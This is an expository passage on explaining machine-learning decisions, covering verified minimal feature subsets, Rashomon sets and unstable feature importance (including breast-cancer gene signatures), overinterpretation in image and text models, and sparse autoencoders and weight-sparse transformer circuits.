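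For neural networks with several layers, the problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder than NP. The algorithm has to search for a subset of features and, for each candidate, check that no setting of the other features would change the prediction. This check alone is NP-hard.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to find minimal subsets of features that guarantee a small network's decision. They write the whole network as a set of constraints. Each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a few inequalities and one on-off variable describe it exactly. The program starts with every feature fixed at its value in the case. For each feature in turn, a solver looks for an input that matches the case on the other fixed features but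 gets a different class. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the program frees the feature. The features still fixed at the end form the minimal subset, and finding it takes one solver check per feature.

They tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features. The faster of their two solvers averaged less than a second per explanation. The average explanation contained 28.5% to 86.7% of the features, depending on the dataset. On one credit dataset with 14 features, explanations ranged from a single feature to all 14. For a similar network that told two handwritten digits apart, each image took 53 seconds to explain, and the explanations contained 64% of the 784 pixels.

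To find the smallest subset, Ignatiev and colleagues use a program that learns from failed guesses. In the loan example, it might guess {income}. The solver finds that an applicant with an income but no history and no guarantor is rejected, so every sufficient subset must contain history or the guarantor. The next guess is a smallest set that meets all the requirements found so far. When a guess is sufficient, it must be a smallest one, because any smaller set would violate a requirement. The search can take exponentially many guesses. It didn't finish within half an hour on three of the datasets, and on the other nine it saved only 0.1 to 2 features on average.

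They also trained four neural networks on the voting data and explained the same Republican's classification with three to five votes, compared with the nine that Shih and colleagues needed. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better. But the four networks and Shih and colleagues' model can compute different functions, so the shorter lists don't show that the nine-vote explanation was longer than necessary.

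### Verified explanations in 2026

Recent programs save time by freeing many features at once. The loan example shows why that is risky, since the applicant can do without either income or the guarantor, but not without both. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, describe a test for whole batches. A verifier first calculates a linear upper bound on each rival class's lead over the predicted class. The program may free a set A of features if, for every rival class,

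b + sum of cⱼ over the features in A ≤ 0

where b bounds the rival's lead at the original input and cⱼ is the most that feature j could add to it. This is much like the test for a linear model. The bound holds for the real network, but it can be loose, so the program may keep features that it could have freed. It therefore recalculates the bound after each batch, with fewer features left to vary, and can finish by testing the remaining ones with an exact solver.

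The experiments compared the new method with VeriX+, the leading earlier program, on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and traffic signs (32 by 32). The fully connected networks had only two hidden layers of ten units each.

| Network | Average size, VeriX+ alone | Average size with FAME | Seconds, VeriX+ alone | Seconds with FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 224 | 14 | 14 |
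| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 114 | 57 | 34 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 333 | 56 | 9 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 322 | 185 | 138 |

FAME was usually faster and its subsets were smaller on three of the four networks. These are still very long lists. (What they look like as pictures is a separate problem.)

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network, with five convolutional layers, on colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated batch search took about 32 minutes per photograph and freed an average of 476 pixels, compared with 241 for the complete program. Either way, more than half the pixels remained in the explanation on average, and nobody could prove that the subsets were minimal.

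Another approach is to use a network that is easier to explain. A neural additive model has the form

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each f is a small neural network that reads one feature. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, adapted the sorting method for linear models. A verifier brackets the lowest value that each curve can reach near the case, just precisely enough to rank the features by how far they could lower the score. The program then finds the cutoff by binary search, so it needs only about log₂ n proofs about the whole model. The result is a smallest subset, while greedy deletion promises only a minimal one.

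| Dataset | Features, new method | Features, greedy deletion | Seconds, new method | Seconds, greedy deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 | 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 | 408 |
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 | 250 |

Greedy deletion here frees the least sensitive features first. On the credit data, this order produced feature sets very close to the smallest size but took three times as long.

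People usually read additive models by plotting the curves. Bassan and colleagues tested whether that is safe by sampling the curves at 1,000 evenly spaced points instead of using proofs. This took only five to seven seconds and gave shorter explanations, but just 31% of them were sufficient on the credit data and 25% on HELOC. The curves can dip between the sampled points, and even a small dip can reverse a close decision.

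Additive models can't represent XOR, or any other rule in which one feature's effect on the score depends on another. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, extended these models with components that each take several features as input. They proved that finding a smallest subset of features that explains a decision is then as hard as it is for general networks, even if the number of features per component is capped.

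They found two ways around this. One is to restrict the interactions so that the features fall into small separate groups. For each group, a verifier bounds how far the score could fall if any given combination of the group's features were free to vary. A solver then uses these bounds to find a smallest sufficient subset. This gave smaller subsets on average than greedy deletion on all nine datasets and was faster on seven. On the COMPAS data, the subsets contained 19.7% of the features and took 40 seconds to find, on average. The better of two versions of greedy deletion kept 23.7% of the features and took 168 seconds.

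The other way allows any pair of features to interact but uses a stricter test of sufficiency. If two components both use a free feature, the program allows the feature to have a different value in each. Suppose the components contribute −2 and 3 when the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The true total is 1 either way, but the program also allows for −2 − 2 = −4, so it keeps the feature fixed. The subsets it finds are always sufficient, but they can be larger than necessary. They were smaller than those of both greedy versions on only four of the nine datasets.

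### Small regions and large subsets

In most of the 2026 results, the features outside the subset could move only a short distance from their original values. In the digit tests, each pixel outside the subset could change by at most 0.05. If such an explanation names income and credit history, those two features settle the decision as long as everything else on the form stays about the same.

The restriction can leave clear-cut decisions with empty explanations, because the empty set is sufficient whenever no small change to the whole case could alter the class. This happens often. In one test by Refaeli and colleagues, the average subset for a breast-cancer dataset contained 1.6% of its 30 features, or about half a feature, so at least half of the explanations must have been empty. A patient given an empty explanation would learn only that small measurement errors didn't affect the diagnosis.

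Lifting the restriction makes the subsets larger. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) let the free features take any value when explaining a convolutional network for traffic signs. They sped up the search by reusing information from the verifier's earlier proofs, but the average explanation still had 844 features. The 70 images were relatively difficult and the search had a time limit, so some subsets may not have been minimal.

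Letting features take any value also creates impossible cases, as shuffling does. If a form records colour as four yes-or-no features, the verifier will check objects that are both red and blue, and it may keep a feature in the explanation only to exclude them. Ruling out impossible cases beforehand shortens the explanation. But then, as with masking by plausible values, the explanation can include a feature that the classifier never uses, because that feature duplicates one it does use.

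Even a short, exact subset doesn't show how the model combined the features. Suppose one bank approves only applicants who have both an income and a credit history, and another approves only those who have both or neither. For an applicant with both, the only minimal sufficient subset at either bank is {income, history}. But the first bank would reject an applicant with neither, while the second would approve them.

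## Is there only one set of features that matters?

Just as one decision can have several minimal sufficient subsets, quite different lists of features can produce equally accurate classifiers. In the XOR puzzle, one classifier can use x₁ and x₂ while another uses x₁ and x₃, and both are always right. The statistician Leo Breiman described this in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect. The name comes from a 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*).

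The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small tolerance of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the class of models considered, such as all decision trees up to four questions deep. L is a model's error, sometimes with a penalty for its size, f* is the best model in F, and ε is the tolerance. If the best tree is wrong on 30% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set includes every tree that is wrong on at most 31%. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note that with just ten features and a depth of four, the set may contain more than 10¹² trees.

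### Two nearly identical features

Suppose that the words "click" and "here" almost always occur together, with a correlation of 0.99. In a sample of 200 emails, "click" has a correlation of 0.41 with the spam label and "here" has a correlation of 0.40. Linear models with one or both words then do about equally well:

| Words in the model | Share of the label's variance explained |
|---|---|
| "click" | 16.8% |
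| "here" | 16.0% |
| Both | 17.0% |

A method that may keep only one word keeps "click". The lasso does the same unless its penalty is tiny. With all variables on the same scale, it gives "click" a weight of 0.41 − λ, and "here" stays at zero as long as

|0.40 − 0.99 × (0.41 − λ)| ≤ λ

which holds for any λ above about 0.003.

However, with 200 emails, the difference between the two correlations typically varies by about 0.01 from sample to sample. That is as large as the lead "click" has in this sample, so "here" could easily come first in another. If the two words are equally good predictors in the long run, the choice between them is random.

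With ten such pairs, there are 1,024 lists of ten words that work about equally well, and two analysts with separate samples would share only five words on average. If the features came in groups of 20 instead of pairs, the analysts would share about one feature in 20. Two methods of making the models sparse kept nearly the same features in the loan and fraud equations, but both used the same data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a new sample would lead to the same features.

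### Gene signatures for breast cancer

Genes form large groups like this because many of them are active at the same time. In 2002, researchers at the Netherlands Cancer Institute published a gene signature, a list of 70 genes whose activity in a breast tumour helps predict whether the cancer will spread. Other teams published their own signatures, which had few genes in common.

*Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* (Kim, 2009) reports that researchers first attributed the differences between signatures to differences in patients, equipment and statistical methods. But Ein-Dor and colleagues then found that a single dataset contained eight separate signatures that predicted outcomes equally well. They calculated that finding a stable signature would require thousands of patients.

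Kim tested this by pooling 1,372 tumour samples from eight breast-cancer datasets. He repeatedly drew a random group of patients and listed the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in that group. With 100 patients per group, two lists shared 1.3% of their genes on average. With 600 patients, they shared 16.6%. Lists from independent studies of that size would probably overlap less, because two random groups of 600 from Kim's pool have about 262 patients in common.

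The predictions were much more stable. Classifiers trained on different groups of 300 patients agreed on 94.6% of predictions for new patients, and with 500 patients they agreed on 96.5%. (These classifiers used every gene that passed a significance test, not just the top 100, so the two results don't describe exactly the same lists.)

Classifiers that agree can both be wrong. Even with 500 training patients, the best method was wrong about 35% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. If two classifiers are each wrong about 35 patients in 100 and agree on 96.5% of all patients, roughly 33 of their errors are on the same patients. The different gene lists apparently captured and missed the same information.

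### Why random genes predict survival

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, showed that we can learn little about a signature's genes from its success. Using data on 295 patients, they first tested three signatures unrelated to cancer, including one for the effect of laughing after a meal and one for "social defeat" in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival.

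They then compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Eleven signatures did worse than the median random set, and only 18 did better than 95% of the random sets. The proportion that passed this test fell from 40% to about 30% in a second group of patients. Larger random sets did especially well, and more than 90% of those with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

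The main reason is that fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and cell growth affects the activity of a great many genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of growth from genes that are active in healthy tissue whenever PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA, is active. In the tumours, 58% of the measured genes correlated with the index. After they adjusted the data for this growth index, most of the signatures lost nearly all their association with survival, though a few remained strong predictors.

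A large random set can measure growth well even if each of its genes measures it badly. Suppose every gene has a correlation of only 0.2 with growth and the rest of its variation is independent of the other genes. The average of k genes then has a correlation with growth of

0.2k / √(k + 0.04k(k − 1))

which is 0.54 for ten genes and 0.90 for 100. Removing the genes known to control cell division doesn't solve the problem, because so many others also carry traces of growth. Venet and colleagues compare this to finding that people live longer in countries with more television sets per household. Both depend on national wealth, and handing out televisions wouldn't make anyone healthier.

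In *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013) replied that a signature with a real biological basis should work in several independent groups of patients, while a random one that worked by chance should fail. They retested the social-defeat signature. In the original data, patients it classed as high-risk died at 2.4 times the rate of the others. In three tests on other patients, the ratios were about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1. Their own 17-gene signature ranked second, twelfth and second against 1,000 random sets in each test.

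Testing on independent patients is better than testing on the original ones, but this reply doesn't refute the main finding. Its tests covered only HER2-positive cancers, a minority of cases, and growth may separate patients less well within one type of cancer than across all types. Venet and colleagues had also repeated their comparison of the 47 signatures in a second group of patients. A signature that measures growth could pass this test in many independent groups without revealing anything new about cancer. The reply also recommends comparing new signatures with random ones, so both sides agree on the most important safeguard.

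A selected set of features can therefore describe one model correctly and still be a poor guide to what matters in the world. If a hospital's test adds up the activity of 70 genes, its doctors can truthfully tell a patient that those genes determined her score. But it would take a search through other models to learn whether another 70 genes would do as well, and an experiment to learn whether a drug that blocks one of the genes would slow the tumour.

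### Importance across all good models

The simplest way to check a list of selected features is to repeat the selection on resampled data and see how much the list changes. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten with five features in common score 5/15 = 0.33. A high score doesn't show that the features are relevant, since a method that always picks the first ten words in the dictionary would score 1. A low score may exaggerate the problem, because replacing "click" with "here" counts as a complete mismatch even if the two words usually appear together.

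Fisher and colleagues instead measure how much a good model can depend on a feature, and how little. They start with a score for a single model, called model reliance:

MR(f) = error of f after shuffling the feature / normal error of f

A score of 1 means the model doesn't use the feature, and a score of 2 means shuffling the feature's values doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest score in the Rashomon set.

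The XOR puzzle illustrates these ranges. Suppose 20% of the labels are flipped at random, so the best possible classifiers are wrong 20% of the time. If one of these classifiers depends fully on a feature, shuffling that feature raises the classifier's error to 50%, for a score of 2.5.

| Feature | Range among the best classifiers | Range if values move only between cases that match on the other features |
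|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 2.5 |
| x₂ | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 1 |
| x₃ (copy of x₂) | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 1 |
| x₄ (noise) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The middle column correctly shows that every good classifier needs x₁ and none uses x₄, while x₂ and x₃ are optional. The last column measures only the information that a feature doesn't share with the others, so it can't distinguish x₂ from noise. Fisher and colleagues suggest this version for questions such as how much a model that predicts promotions relies on information from a person's wealth that their age doesn't already provide.

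Neither column shows that a good classifier can ignore either x₂ or x₃ but not both. To see this, the analyst has to shuffle the two together, which gives a score of 2.5 for each of the best classifiers. The definition allows joint shuffling, but the analyst has to know which features to group.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites criminal justice as a field where mistakes about how much a feature matters have led to confusion and accusations of racial bias. Fisher and colleagues applied their ranges to COMPAS by studying a broad class of models that predict its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which is a weaker assumption than assuming a particular formula for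 COMPAS.

The ranges can be unstable. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled an artificial dataset of 124 cases 500 times and found the Rashomon set for each resample. The smallest set had ten models and the largest had over ten thousand. On a scale where 0 means no importance, one feature's range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst could therefore call the feature optional or essential, depending on the resample.

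Their remedy is to average over resamples. For each one, they find all the good models and calculate how important feature j is to each of them. The Rashomon importance distribution is then

RIDⱼ(k) = average over resamples of (share of good models in which j's importance is at most k)

The distribution weights every resample equally, however many good models it has. Suppose a feature is useless in 2 of 10 good models in one resample and in 9,000 of 10,000 in another. The share in the distribution is then (20% + 90%)/2 = 55%, whereas pooling all the models would give about 90%.

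In simulations with known formulas, ranges from this method contained a feature's true importance about 95% of the time. For each rival method, there was at least one feature whose true importance the ranges almost never contained. Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high HIV activity in 14,614 infected cells. The top gene was LINC00486, which nobody had linked to HIV before. On average across resamples, it had some importance in 78.4% of good models.

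Donnelly and colleagues overstate this result when they present it as strong evidence that good models need the gene. In 96.2% of resamples, the gene's range of importance included zero, so at least one good model could do without it. All the cells also came from just two donors, and resampling cells can't show how much the result would vary between people. The gene is a reasonable candidate for a laboratory experiment, which is how they propose to use such results.

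### Listing the good models

These methods require all or at least a large part of the Rashomon set, which researchers can now compute for much larger problems than they could a few years ago. SORTD, a program by Arslan and colleagues, lists sparse decision trees from best to worst. For each possible first question, it keeps a sorted list of solutions for the left and right branches. Suppose the two best left branches have scores of 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right branches have scores of 0.10 and 0.32, where lower is better. The best tree then scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and the next scores 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42. SORTD keeps the tree that scores 0.50 in a queue, and computes further solutions only when they are needed.

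This order is useful because an analyst can often learn nearly as much from the first hundred trees as from the first ten thousand. On 26 of 29 datasets, the five most important features in the top 100 trees closely matched those in the top 10,000, with a Jaccard index of at least 0.8. With just the best tree, the match was this close on 19 datasets. The full feature ranking was less stable, and even 100 trees reproduced it well on only 17 datasets.

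The program in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gains speed by not guaranteeing a complete list. It quickly builds one decent subtree for each branch of a question and abandons the question if the two subtrees together score worse than the allowed limit. It could therefore miss a good tree whose branches are hard to find. But on the 22 datasets where a complete list was available for comparison, it found more than 98% of the good trees on average. On one dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, it took 35 seconds, while SORTD took 34 hours.

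*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) adapts an exact search for sparse linear models that rules out whole groups of feature sets at once. Normally, the search drops a group when nothing in it can beat the best model found so far. To collect the Rashomon set, it drops a group only when nothing in it can come within, say, 10% of the best model's loss. Liu and Lodi count sets of features instead of individual models, because each set allows infinitely many models with slightly different weights.

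Liu and Lodi tried this on artificial data with 1,000 features, ten of which determined the label's probability. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. The search collected the 1,000 best sets of up to ten features, and they counted how often each feature appeared. Nearly all the most frequent features were among the true ten, but feature 599 appeared in place of one of them, its neighbour feature 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests that they are almost interchangeable, and someone with only the best model would not have known this.

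A low count is harder to interpret. If 20 near-copies of a feature are equally good, and each good model uses one of them, each copy appears in only 5% of the models. An analyst who considers each count separately could discard all 20, even though every good model needs one of them.

### Choosing a model for its explanation

Many people now leave the choice of model to automated tools, which train a range of models and return the one with the best score. Someone who doesn't like its explanation can look through the runners-up for one they prefer, a practice known as x-hacking. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measured how much room two such tools, AutoGluon and H2O, leave for this on 28 datasets. For each feature, they calculated the share of near-best models that rank it among their k most important. Their score is

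1 − (the largest such share for any feature)

At 0.6, even the most widely agreed feature is in the top k of only 40% of the models.

AutoGluon's models mostly ranked features similarly, with scores close to zero on most datasets at small tolerances. H2O's scores were much higher and varied more. The set-up may explain part of this gap, because Woźnica and colleagues limited H2O to 20 models to avoid running out of memory and measured feature importance differently for some of those models. Shuffling a feature and reading a neural network's weights can produce different rankings even for the same model.

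They also write that a score of zero leaves no room for manipulation, but a score of zero only requires the models to agree on one feature. If every near-best loan model has income among its top five features, the score is zero even if the other four differ. A bank could still pick a model that ranks an applicant's postcode twentieth over an equally accurate one that ranks it second.

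## Does the approach work for images and text, where single inputs mean little?

For images and text, feature removal often returns a surprisingly short list of inputs, but the list is hard to interpret. A bank's customer can understand a list that contains income and postcode, but a list of pixels is useless as an explanation. Single words are a little better, though much of their meaning comes from the words around them.

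### Photographs with 5% of their pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied their sufficient input subsets procedure to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. They masked each photograph's 1,024 pixels one at a time with the average colour, starting with the least important, until only 5%, about 51 pixels, remained.

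The result looks to a person like a few coloured dots on a blank background. The networks classified it almost as well as the full photograph, with slightly higher confidence on average. The table gives accuracy for three standard image-classifier designs.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
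| Full | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Four people tried the same task on 100 photographs that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels, the people were right 19.2% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see full photographs. Colour probably helped, since a lot of blue suggests a ship, a bird or an aeroplane. They did much better with 30% or 50% of the pixels. The sample was tiny and they had no practice with masked images, but the gap is so wide that neither problem matters much.

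Carter and colleagues also tested a network trained on ImageNet, using a faster search that masks many pixels at once. On average, 9% of a photograph's pixels were enough for the network to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the pixels clustered along the borders, although the objects are usually near the centre.

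They conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but the evidence does not fully support this. The faster search also favoured the edges of CIFAR-10 photographs, while the original search found different pixels that were equally sufficient. So border pixels can be enough to produce the label, but another search might have found enough pixels in the middle.

### Questions cut to one word

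Something similar happens with text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They defined the importance of word i as

f(y | all words) − f(y | all words except i)

where f is the model's confidence in its original prediction y. In practice they estimated this from the slope of the output, and they searched several orders of removal to find the shortest result.

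One model answered questions about a passage. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly picked out the Colorado Springs experiments with a confidence of 0.78. When Feng and colleagues cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues tested two more tasks. In one, the model answered questions about a picture. In the other, it decided whether a first sentence implied a second, contradicted it, or did neither, and they shortened only the second sentence. The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words for both passages and pictures, and the shortened sentences averaged 1.5. People who saw the shortened questions scored 32% on passages and 41% on pictures, compared with 81% and 76% for people who saw the originals. When other people saw a shortened input next to one with random words removed, they chose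 between the two almost evenly.

### Shortcuts in the data or unnatural inputs?

These results may mean that the models have learned real shortcuts. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which were there because a dermatologist had already suspected cancer. The sentence-pair data has a known shortcut too. The wording of the second sentence often gives away the answer, so a model can do quite well without seeing the first. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced examples from one model to a model of another design, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Random guesses among three answers would agree about a third of the time, so most of the reduced examples probably reflect something in the data.

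The other possibility is that masking creates inputs so strange that the model's response to them is little guide to its behavior on ordinary inputs. The results on photographs give this explanation more support. Networks trained on full photographs did no better than chance on random sets of 51 pixels, so they could not sensibly handle a mostly blank image. A search that tries thousands of maskings can therefore find the few pixels that happen to keep the model's confidence high.

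The selected pixels also worked badly for other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, 29.2% for ResNet20 and 27.5% for VGG16. If the pixels were a shortcut that any network learns from these photographs, the second ResNet18 should have classified them well too. Carter and colleagues suggest that each network learned different shortcuts. That is possible, but the results would look the same if the search had found the quirks of a single network.

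Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because nobody trains a model to be unsure about nonsense. So they did. They trained their models further to maximise

sum of log f(y | x) over normal inputs + λ × sum of H over reduced inputs

where H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the model considers all answers equally likely. Accuracy on normal inputs changed by less than one percentage point. But the question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", and people's score on the shortened passage questions rose from 32% to 52%. The same training with randomly shortened inputs had no such effect. A model can therefore keep its accuracy on ordinary questions while its minimal explanations change a lot, which suggests that "did" mainly described how the old model reacted to fragments.

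Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on only the selected 5% of pixels in each photograph. These networks were about as accurate as networks trained and tested on full photographs, even when a network of a different design had selected the pixels. The selected pixels therefore seem to contain patterns that hold for new photographs, rather than just noise to which one network overreacts.

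But retraining doesn't show that those pixels were informative before the search selected them. The search used the whole photograph and a trained network's prediction, and it kept the pixels that best supported that prediction. The choice of pixels can therefore reveal the prediction, as in the leakage that undermines ROAR. Identifying one of ten categories takes only 3.3 bits, while the choice of 51 pixels out of 1,024 could carry about 288. On artificially distorted photographs, the selecting networks classified 70.7%, 75.2% and 74.0% of the masked images correctly, and the new networks classified 70.6%, 75.3% and 73.3% correctly. We would expect such similar accuracies if the new networks had mostly learned to infer the selecting networks' predictions from the choice of pixels, though the similarity doesn't prove that they did.

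Choosing pixels at random can't leak the category, because the choice doesn't depend on the photograph. Networks trained on random 5% subsets of the pixels were right about half the time, five times as often as by guessing. This is good evidence that scattered pixels carry information about the category. As with any retraining, it doesn't show which pixels a network trained on full photographs uses.

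One remedy is to mask a random 20% of the pixels in both training and testing. This made the sufficient subsets larger. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points on normal photographs but rose by 5 to 6 points on distorted ones, so the networks trained without masking probably depended on some fragile patterns. All the networks in these two studies use designs from 2018 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current models.

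### Features learned inside the network

Even a correct list of 51 pixels would be a poor explanation. It might be better to explain a decision by what the network computes from the pixels or words. Burrell tried this by looking for strokes and loops in the digit network's hidden units, but didn't find them. Larger networks have the same problem, because a single unit (or neuron) often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, a particular combination of many neurons' outputs.

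A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It takes the list of numbers x that one part of the original network outputs and rebuilds it as

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + error

Each v is the direction of a learned feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the directions and the way the autoencoder calculates each f to minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of the f's. The second term is the lasso's penalty again, and it sets most of the f's to zero for any given input.

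Suppose x has two numbers and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild (3, 4) as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 of the third alone, for a penalty of 5λ. The latter has the smaller penalty and uses one feature instead of two. If the network often produces outputs along (0.6, 0.8), there is a good chance that this direction represents something meaningful. The features are constructed, like principal components, so researchers have to work out what they mean. They look at the passages where a feature is most active and the words it makes more likely, then label it.

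Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 learned features for every number in x. Crowdworkers rated the features as much easier to interpret than neurons. To find which features matter for a behaviour, Marks and colleagues used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They let the model read the first, replaced one feature's value with the value it has for the second, and measured how much the model's preference moved from "is" to "are". There are far too many features to test each one this way, so they used an approximation,

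effect ≈ slope of the preference × (new value − old value)

which they can calculate for many features at once. The features with the largest effects, together with the connections between them, form a circuit.

They measured how much of the behaviour a circuit C explains by masking everything outside it with average values:

(m(C) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb. Fewer than 100 learned features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the 86-part circuit that was drawn and labelled by hand scored only 0.21, and the circuits that explain most of the behaviour are harder to read.

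### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marks and colleagues also used learned features to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, deliberately using only male professors and female nurses. Gender matched profession in every example, so the training data gave no indication of which one the classifier was meant to predict.

They found a circuit of 67 learned features behind the classifier's decisions, inspected each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to the task. Many of these promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. They set all 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The middle column below shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows its lowest accuracy among the four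 groups.

| Classifier | Right about profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 learned features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, trained further on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, even though the repair used no new labelled biographies. Removing neurons worked much worse, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose which ones to remove. They couldn't have chosen the neurons by hand because almost none had a recognisable meaning.

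The test was easy in some ways, because Marks and colleagues had built the bias themselves and gender is a shortcut that anyone would recognise. The edited classifier also still used everything in the language model outside the 55 features. So they showed that people can identify and remove an unwanted influence without understanding the rest of the decision.

The autoencoder's error term, the part of its input that it fails to rebuild, is a more serious limit. It held 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia's outputs, and removing it from the main pathway between layers badly damaged the model's grammar. Nobody can label the error term, and a gender signal could survive there after an engineer deleted every feature with "female" in its name.

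Learned features can also misrepresent the steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a related tool on a toy model whose workings are known. The toy model computes its answer in several steps, but the tool can replace these with a sum of one-step calculations that gives the same output. Even perfect features could mislead, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, because two features that are never active together can still appear strongly connected, even though the connection plays no role.

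Some researchers doubt that autoencoders are needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in one type of layer describe a language model's behaviour as sparsely as the learned features do. But their result is about how many parts a circuit needs, and a short list of neurons doesn't help if nobody can say what each one does.

### Networks with few connections

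Another approach is to train a network simple enough to read without a second network to translate it. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, as in iterative hard thresholding. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

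They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer a typical probability of about 86%, with every other part of the network frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Masking the circuit but nothing else badly damaged performance on the task.

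The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones.
2. At the end of the text, a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
3. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

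Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among ten symbols give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict a new error so precisely, which makes this result better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit.

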